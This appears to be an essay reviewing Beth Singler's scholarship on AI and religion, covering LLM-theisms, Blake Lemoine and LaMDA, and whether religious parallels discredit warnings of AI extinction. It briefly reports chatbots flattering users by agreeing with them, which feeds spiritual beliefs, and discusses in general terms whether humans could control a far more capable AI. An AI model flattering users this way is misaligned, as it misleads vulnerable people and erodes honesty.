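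In 2023 the Brazilian journal *Debates do NER* published four responses to the study. Kołodziejska (2023), in *Comentário de Kołodziejska a Singler*, compares the tweets with the Turing Church and sees awe and a sense of a higher power in both. Machado (2023) attributes the results to Singler's combination of the anthropology of religion and digital anthropology. Evolvi (2023), in *Comment by Evolvi to Singler*, notes that Singler uses the tweets to argue against the idea that modern life has lost its enchantment, but does not use a specific definition of religion. The lack of a definition matters more here than in the rest of her work, because without one nobody can say whether a YouTuber's gratitude is evidence that religion is surviving or that an old word is changing its meaning.

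The debate also drew on the sociologist Émile Durkheim's distinction between religion, which binds people into a community, and magic, in which separate clients go to a magician for help. People who sell tips on getting YouTube's algorithm to promote videos are more like magicians, since their customers compete with each other for views.

Singler's reply, *AI Gods, Jeans Gods, and Thrift Gods* (2023), opens with another objection. If a friend on a night out says "those jeans are really blessing you", nobody concludes that she thinks jeans are a god. Singler answers that the stakes differ. She and Eiviler write in their later chapter that the "thrift gods" may smile on someone hunting through a second-hand shop but do not shape that person's life, whereas algorithmic systems already decide outcomes in finance, health and war. They acknowledge that humans and companies set the systems' weights.

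That is a good reason to care more about the algorithm than about jeans, but it doesn't answer the objection, which was about what speakers believe. A mortgage lender also decides outcomes, and borrowers don't usually talk about it in religious terms. The algorithm's hidden workings explain the religious language better than the stakes do, whether or not the speakers mean it.

### Four questions in one

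People often ask Singler after her talks whether AI will create a religion. Her 2023 article on the question, which Singler and Eiviler summarise, shows that the answer depends on where people think religions come from. If humans make them, the question could mean any of three things:

1. Will AI found a religion, in the way humans have?
2. Will AI inspire humans to found one, as natural events and charismatic people have done?
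3. Will AI produce a false religion that distracts people from the true one?

The third reading requires a true religion for comparison, so it already relies on the other assumption, that religion comes from a god or gods. Under that assumption, a fourth question is whether an AI could have a real religious experience and become a believer.

The second question is the easiest, because the existence of Way of the Future and the Turing Church already answers it. On the first, Vernon reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that many religions rest on texts that believers attribute to a non-human intelligence, so it would be a small step for a group to accept a text from an AI as inspired. Chatbots can certainly write such texts. Cheres and colleagues describe experiments in which people asked chatbots to invent religions and got "The Path of Luma" and "Luminara", both with themes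 of inner light and cosmic unity. But a text needs followers to become a religion. Singler also mentions the counter-argument that religion is mainly bodily practice and ritual knowledge, such as taking communion, which a machine can describe but not do.

A stranger candidate is the Church of Molt, or Crustafarianism, which took shape in early 2026 in posts by AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for such agents. AI and Faith includes it in its list. It is the nearest thing so far to an AI founding a religion, but people set up the agents and could tell them what to post, so it is hard to know how much the agents came up with on their own.

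The answers Singler collected on whether AI can create a religion include more kinds of "yes" than "no". Among people who already had a low opinion of religion before they considered AI, some say AI is too rational to create one, while others expect it to do so because it will turn out just like us.

Fiction has long taken up the fourth question. In Isaac Asimov's story "Reason" (1941), robots develop religious beliefs. In Zoltan Istvan's *The Jesus Singularity*, an AI trained on Christian values believes it is the messiah, with bad results. Istvan has run for office as a transhumanist, and Singler reads his story as a warning about religion more than about machines.

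### Blake Lemoine and the soul of LaMDA

The fourth question came up outside fiction in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who called the chatbot LaMDA sentient, said that his opinion was based on his religious beliefs. LaMDA had told him it had a soul, and Lemoine asked publicly who he was to tell God where souls could go.

Singler's case study on such claims is titled "AI 'Consciousness', 'Sentience', or 'Souls'?", and the three words mean different things. Sentience is the ability to feel things such as pain. Consciousness usually means having any experience at all. Researchers disagree about how to test a machine for either, but they can argue about evidence. A soul, as many Christians understand it, is something God gives, and no test of a chatbot could show whether God had done so. Lemoine's critics treated the question as one about engineering, but for him it was partly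 about whether God is free to give a machine a soul.

People who don't share Lemoine's beliefs can respond to machines in a similar way. *'Turing Animism' and the Disenchantment of Social Cognition* (2026) argues that humans evolved to attribute being, moral status and sometimes something like a soul to non-human things. Users form bonds with chatbots even when they know that nobody is inside. If this is right, Lemoine used his faith to describe a reaction that many people have.

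### Gods inside the chatbot

Since 2023 some people have come to believe they have already met a machine god, rather than expecting one in the future. Singler calls these beliefs *LLM-theisms*, after large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and has written a chapter about them for a German anthology on religion and AI. Her main example began when Matthew Watkins and Jessica Rumbelow found that some odd strings in a model's vocabulary produced uncanny output. One was the name Leilan, and another resembled the username of a cryptocurrency expert. Pictures generated from the names seemed to show a goddess of light and a dark "troll god".

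According to Singler, Watkins knew that one name probably came from cryptocurrency material in the training data, but still took it as a sign of something transcendent. He coined the term "LLM theism". A small community has since formed around Leilan, with AI-generated priestesses and AI-generated professors who comment on her "transmissions". Singler sent some of this commentary to theologians at Cambridge without saying where it came from. One found it "long on rhetoric" and suspected that AI had helped write it. Singler calls such writing *pseudo-etic* because it comes from within the movement but imitates a scholar's outside view, which anthropologists call "etic".

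Most of what Singler is sent is much less organised. Every week people send her examples of a "spiritual artificial consciousness" they believe they have found in an ordinary chatbot. She suggests that this is partly due to the Barnum effect, the tendency to hear general statements as personal, which also helps make horoscopes convincing. Chatbots also flatter users by tending to agree with them. In TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God*, she attributes the effect to design choices shaped by commercial interests and to a human tendency to deify. In 2024 she wrote a paper with Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London, about spiritual conversations with a chatbot.

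Cheres and colleagues tried to study such beliefs on a larger scale, under the name *GPTheology*. They searched six Reddit forums, ranging from r/singularity to r/Christianity, for phrases such as "worship AI", "AI cult" and "pray to AI", and collected 2,051 posts and comments. A language model then extracted 7,857 religious or spiritual points from these texts. The researchers repeatedly merged the points closest in meaning, with the model summarizing each merged group, until 29 "trees" of related ideas remained.

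The results fell under four themes: apocalyptic prophecy, salvation, prayer and ritual, and clashes with traditional religion. Some users hoped to escape death by uploading their minds. Others described simulated conversations with dead relatives as a blessing. One user stayed polite to chatbots in the hope of being spared in the AI revolution. Some Christians wondered whether merging brains with AI would create the Antichrist.

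The study is a useful catalogue of ideas, but Cheres and colleagues claim too much for it. They say the religious framing arose "organically" from the discussions, even though they had searched for religious phrases and then told a model to extract religious points. They also describe a rising "sect", but their method doesn't measure growth or membership, and it groups Christians who call AI demonic with users who pray to it. Heidelberg University's *AI and Religion* (2026) is broader still. It proposes that AI stories, public displays and everyday use together form an "Artificial Religion", a definition so broad that it could include asking a chatbot for a recipe.

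Newspapers use a category of their own, "AI psychosis". *From chatbots to astral intelligences* challenges it with cases from Reddit, YouTube, TikTok and Facebook in which people hold spiritual beliefs about AI but show no sign of paranoia or delusion. These cases show that the label doesn't fit everyone, but not how many people it does fit. Singler asks whether the press would worry as much if the conversations weren't spiritual, and suspects that old fears about cults shape the coverage. She may be right about the press's choice of words. But the 2025 *Rolling Stone* article she cites was about people losing loved ones to these fantasies, and their families have reason to worry whether or not the conversations were spiritual.

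## Does a likeness to religion tell us whether AI risk is real?

A likeness to religion can be a reason to trust some people's fear of AI less, but it can't show that the danger is unreal. Writers on the subject often treat three claims as one: that talk of AI risk borrows religious forms, that belief in the risk does for people what religion does for believers, and that the fear is therefore unfounded.

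Singler argues throughout her book that ideas about AI borrow from religion. Lemasters quotes her view that communities trying to create advanced AI have visions of humanity that "owe debts to existing theologies and eschatologies" (p. 182). She claims more cautiously that these ideas also function as religion. She discusses this as implicit religion, mostly in relation to particular habits such as the giving pledge. She doesn't argue that the fear of AI is unfounded, and her methodological agnosticism would rule that out.

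Other writers do move from likeness to dismissal. The theologian William Grassie, quoted in a CTNS brief, calls the Singularity movement "a kind of secular religion" and also "science fiction as social movement", as if comparing it to religion were the same as dismissing it. *There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater* (2024), an article in *Religions*, argues that apocalyptic rhetoric obscures what is "functionally still just a tool".

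Singler comes closest to them in a short essay for Campbell and Cheong's collection *Thinking Tools on AI, Religion & Culture* (2023). She calls existential risk a story about a "god-to-come" that only certain voices can placate, and says it may share some flaws of older apocalypses. The flaw she describes is neglect of the natural world, which is about how people behave while they wait for an apocalypse and doesn't settle whether one is coming. But she also reports the AI ethicists' view that people should attend to the "very real risks" of biased algorithms and lost jobs, and never says that extinction is a real risk too, so a reader could reasonably think she agrees with the ethicists.

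### From likeness to falsehood

Written out in full, the dismissive argument goes like this:

1. Warnings of human extinction from AI follow the pattern of a religious apocalypse.
2. Religious apocalypses come from human hopes and fears, and the ends they predict have not arrived.
3. Therefore the warnings about AI also come from hopes and fears, and the extinction they predict will not happen.

Even if both premises are true, the last part of the conclusion doesn't follow. Inferring it is an example of the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin. A climate campaigner may sound like a preacher, but that has no bearing on whether carbon dioxide warms the atmosphere. Likewise, whether people could control a machine far more capable than themselves depends on the machine and the controls.

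Warnings of extinction from AI are also less like religious prophecy than they seem. Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, points out that an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, while extinction ends it and leaves nobody in the universe to care. Singler's own definition of an apocalypse requires a better world to replace the old one, and a warning of extinction alone doesn't include one.

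Moynihan compares the quarrel over AI with an older one about the idea of progress. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the idea was Christian eschatology in disguise, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the world had repeatedly failed to end, and that people had gradually come to see history as their own work. In his view, the idea of progress filled the gap that eschatology had left, and people then expected too much of it, such as an account of history's purpose.

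Moynihan suspects something similar is happening with AI. He thinks the risks are very real but that old expectations distort how people describe them. His main example is the hope that an AI with the right values would give us a final, perfect answer to how to live. He admits he may have overreached in the same way at the end of his own book on extinction. On his account, the religious inheritance is a better reason to doubt the promised paradise than the feared catastrophe. Moynihan is a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre for existential risk, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the admission about his own book makes him more credible.

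### When belief is poor evidence

A better version of the dismissive argument starts from the premise that a belief's origins don't determine whether it is true. Most people can't judge the technical case for AI risk, so they have to rely on others who seem to know. If those others would have believed the story whatever the evidence, their belief gives us very little reason to think it is true.

A person's worry about AI is weaker evidence of danger if people like her would probably worry anyway. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that you think there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous, and then you meet somebody who is worried about it. If 90% of people like her would worry when the danger was real and only 10% when it wasn't, her worry should raise your estimate to 50%. But if 80% would worry even when there was no danger, your estimate should rise only to about 11%.

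So when people love a story for its own sake, their belief in it is very weak evidence that it's true. But your estimate never falls below the original 10%, because showing that they would have believed it anyway isn't evidence that it's false. Nor does it weaken any argument that you can check for yourself.

People might believe in AI risk whatever the evidence, if the belief meets a psychological need. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, thinks that tech culture recycles religious patterns because humans evolved them to cope with anxiety about life, death and the future. This plausibly explains why people hope to upload their minds, but it is a poor explanation of why anyone afraid of death would turn to a story in which everybody dies. Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, suggests an answer in Religion News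 Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. Some believers find talk of the end reassuring because they believe they are on the side of the power that can bring it about. People who think their own field could end the world may enjoy a similar sense of importance.

That can't explain everyone. In May 2023 hundreds of people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. One of the prizewinners, Geoffrey Hinton, had spent decades developing neural networks. Campbell and Cheong recount that he left Google that month after concluding that the current generation of AI had crossed a line. He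 changed his mind about his life's work, so he doesn't seem like someone who would have believed the story whatever happened.

The same test applies to people who aren't worried. They also have motives unrelated to evidence, including money and the wish not to sound like cranks.

### Yudkowsky on cults

Yudkowsky addressed this sort of charge in *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007), before anyone on LessWrong had heard of Roko's Basilisk. The essay begins with an allegation that Wikipedia's top administrators kept a secret mailing list and had become obsessed with banning critics. Yudkowsky argued that every group with an unusual goal drifts towards cultishness unless it keeps resisting, as a house warms up in summer once the air conditioning is off. He therefore saw no need to look for a deep moral flaw in the wish to organise the world's knowledge. The drift "may have nothing to do with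 whether the Cause is truly Noble". He thought people should ask how cultish a group is, and in what ways, rather than whether it is a cult.

He included his own side in this. He wrote that calling your great idea "rationality" protects you no better than putting a sign on your house that says "Cold!"

This is a good answer to the crude argument, because if good and bad causes both turn cultish, cultishness is weak evidence about a cause's merits. But it supports much of the better version, because members of a cultish group hold their beliefs partly out of loyalty, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. One commenter asked whether a cult of rationality was at least easier to criticise, because it had publicly accepted a standard. Another replied that it could redefine "rationality" to exclude the critic's methods.

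The worry was reasonable. In Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, several interviewees say that Yudkowsky's essays provide the raw material for a cult. The article adds that he shows little interest in running one and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

### How much does "religion" take in?

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought that the movement against global warming was a religion and also that the climate sceptics were wrong about the science. These opinions are consistent, so calling a movement a religion doesn't show that its claims are false.

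Some scholars call transhumanism a religion outright. *Transhumanist Religious Experience* (Horváth and Lovász, 2026) uses the psychologist William James's definition of religion as what individuals feel, do and experience in relation to whatever they consider divine, which can include "any object that is godlike". James thought mystical experiences had four marks: they defy description, feel like knowledge, soon pass, and happen to people without their control. Horváth and Lovász apply these ideas to transhumanists and even ask whether video conferencing could be an early transhumanist ritual, since it lets people leave their bodies behind. That standard is so broad that it could also count office workers' video meetings in 2020 as religious rituals.

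James's definition fits people who await a godlike machine better than it fits an engineer who tests chatbots for dangerous behaviour and regards nothing as divine. A definition based on what religion does for people could include the engineer if she has an urgent cause, a close community and a habit of donating. But it would then also include many political activists and environmentalists. Moynihan notes that opponents already accuse climate scientists and "woke" politics of being religious.

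Critics of AI safety can therefore call much of the work on AI risk religious only if they define religion broadly. By that definition the climate movement is religious too, so being religious is no longer a sign of being wrong. Horváth and Lovász don't treat it as such a sign anyway, because they follow James, who judged beliefs by their effects on people's lives and not by their origins.

### The Millerites and the forecasters

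Failed prophecy is a fairer comparison because it concerns how people handle evidence. The Millerites were an American Christian movement that expected Jesus to return in the 1840s. In her 2023 essay, Singler recalls that they turned away from farming and harvesting. Jesus did not appear, and the movement split and partly collapsed. The Millerites had worked out the date from the Bible, so hardly any event could change it until the day had passed.

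The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has changed its dates more than once. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), AI overtakes human AI researchers in 2027. Its forecasters later expected this to take longer, then shortened their forecasts again in November 2026.

Prophets usually postpone the end of the world after their predicted date passes. These forecasters moved their dates both earlier and later before any deadline had passed, which looks more like weather forecasting than like what the Millerites did.

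Revising a date doesn't make it reliable, since forecasters can follow the mood of their field as well as the evidence. Johnson also points out that religious and AI predictions of doom both tend to be conditional, with some people spared if they are faithful or if developers align AI with human values. Such a condition can become an excuse when the predicted end doesn't come.

The AI Futures Project could be right about when AI will be able to do certain things and still be wrong about the danger of extinction.

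The evidence has also changed since Singler's fieldwork in the 2010s. The people she studied were arguing about machines that did not exist, but people can now argue from how systems in daily use behave. In a talk, Singler gives the comic example of Father Justin, a Catholic chatbot that recommended baptising babies in Gatorade.

Bad advice about baptism is far less serious than extinction, but the chatbot's builders presumably didn't want it to give that advice. This counts against the view that AI is just a tool whose use depends on its designers and users. People can also worry about such behaviour without drawing on the Book of Revelation.

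### Criti-hype and two letters

Singler thinks scholars of religion and religious believers can help with the debate because they know the history of such expectations and understand the power of stories. In her 2023 essay, she describes a growing schism between AI ethics and AI risk. She compares it to the division in some faiths between people who work in the here and now and people who await a time of tribulation or the arrival of a god.

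Singler and Eiviler give an example of how this training is useful. After Hurricane Helene, AI-generated pictures of sad children holding puppies spread online, and one user wrote, "Nobody cares if the pic is real or not". Scholars of religion are used to studying beliefs that don't depend on a picture being genuine. This helps them explain why a story about AI spreads and who gains from it, but it doesn't help them predict what an AI system will do.

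Singler and Eiviler also recommend suspicion of "criti-hype", criticism that inflates what it attacks, and they apply the term to the 2023 warnings about AI. This suspicion is partly justified. Johnson describes a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon's Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways before viewers learn that Alexa+ is the product being advertised. He also reports that Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, two critics of the AI industry, argue that some people who sign statements about AI risk are sincere but others use the danger as "a splashy way to hype their power" and attract investment.

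But "criti-hype" is not a neutral term, because calling a warning inflated requires a view about how big the danger from AI is. Methodological agnosticism is supposed to keep such views out. A scholar can observe, without such a view, that a warning benefits the person who gives it.

Singler and Eiviler also confuse two documents. They quote the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement of 30 May 2023, but call it a "pause letter" and link to a different text. The statement doesn't call for a pause. The pause letter was Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which appeared on 22 March and asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Singler and Eiviler also write that Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for governments to be willing to bomb rogue data centres, responded to public calls that included the May statement.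 The article came out before that statement, and Business Insider reported at the time that he was answering the March letter.

The mix-up affects the charge of hype, which fits the May extinction statement better than the March letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the statement, which committed them to nothing and made their products sound powerful. The six-month pause that the letter called for would have cost their companies a great deal.

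The March letter doesn't fit Singler's schism very well either. Its questions cover propaganda and job losses as well as the loss of control over civilisation, and the first paper in its notes is about the dangers of language models, by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who are leading figures in AI ethics.

Singler's 2023 essay had described the May statement correctly, but it makes a different mistake by defining existential risk as a danger from "fully sentient" AI. The statement doesn't mention sentience, and the usual argument doesn't depend on it, since a machine's abilities and aims could make it dangerous whether or not it feels anything. A sentient machine is much more like a god than a merely capable machine is, so the definition makes the religious comparison look closer than it is.

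### Should Singler say what she thinks?

Two reviewers noticed how much Singler withholds judgment. The Terasem reviewer wished that she would say what she really thinks, but found no other fault and still called her detachment "the right perspective". Lemasters warns that philosophers of religion may find the book thin on ontology (what kinds of things exist) and on norms. For example, it does not settle whether religions ought to adopt AI or whether a digital space can be an authentic place for religion, though he doesn't think an introduction has to settle such questions.

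The Terasem review is a good argument for neutrality. The reviewer found the book clear and insightful on material he knew as an insider, and people seldom say that about a scholar who has just told them they are wrong. Singler and Eiviler add that a non-normative approach makes room for views of AI from outside the West and the technology industry. The drawback is that Singler doesn't tell readers whether to worry about superintelligence. But an anthropologist who did would be relying on other people's expertise.

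Singler is more open about her opinions in *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope*, a talk for the Sea of Faith network. She objects to AI's environmental harm and to its reliance on workers in countries that are struggling economically to refine the systems. She prefers not to use large language models because companies built them on authors' work without consulting them. She accepts that some people find AI very useful, and says that whether she is closer to hope or despair depends on the issue.

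In her gloomiest passage, Singler compares AI-generated text to bindweed, an invasive plant, saying that it is strangling human research and expertise as it spreads across the internet. She says she might be closer to the "Doomers" on this point, although extinction is not among her own objections to AI.
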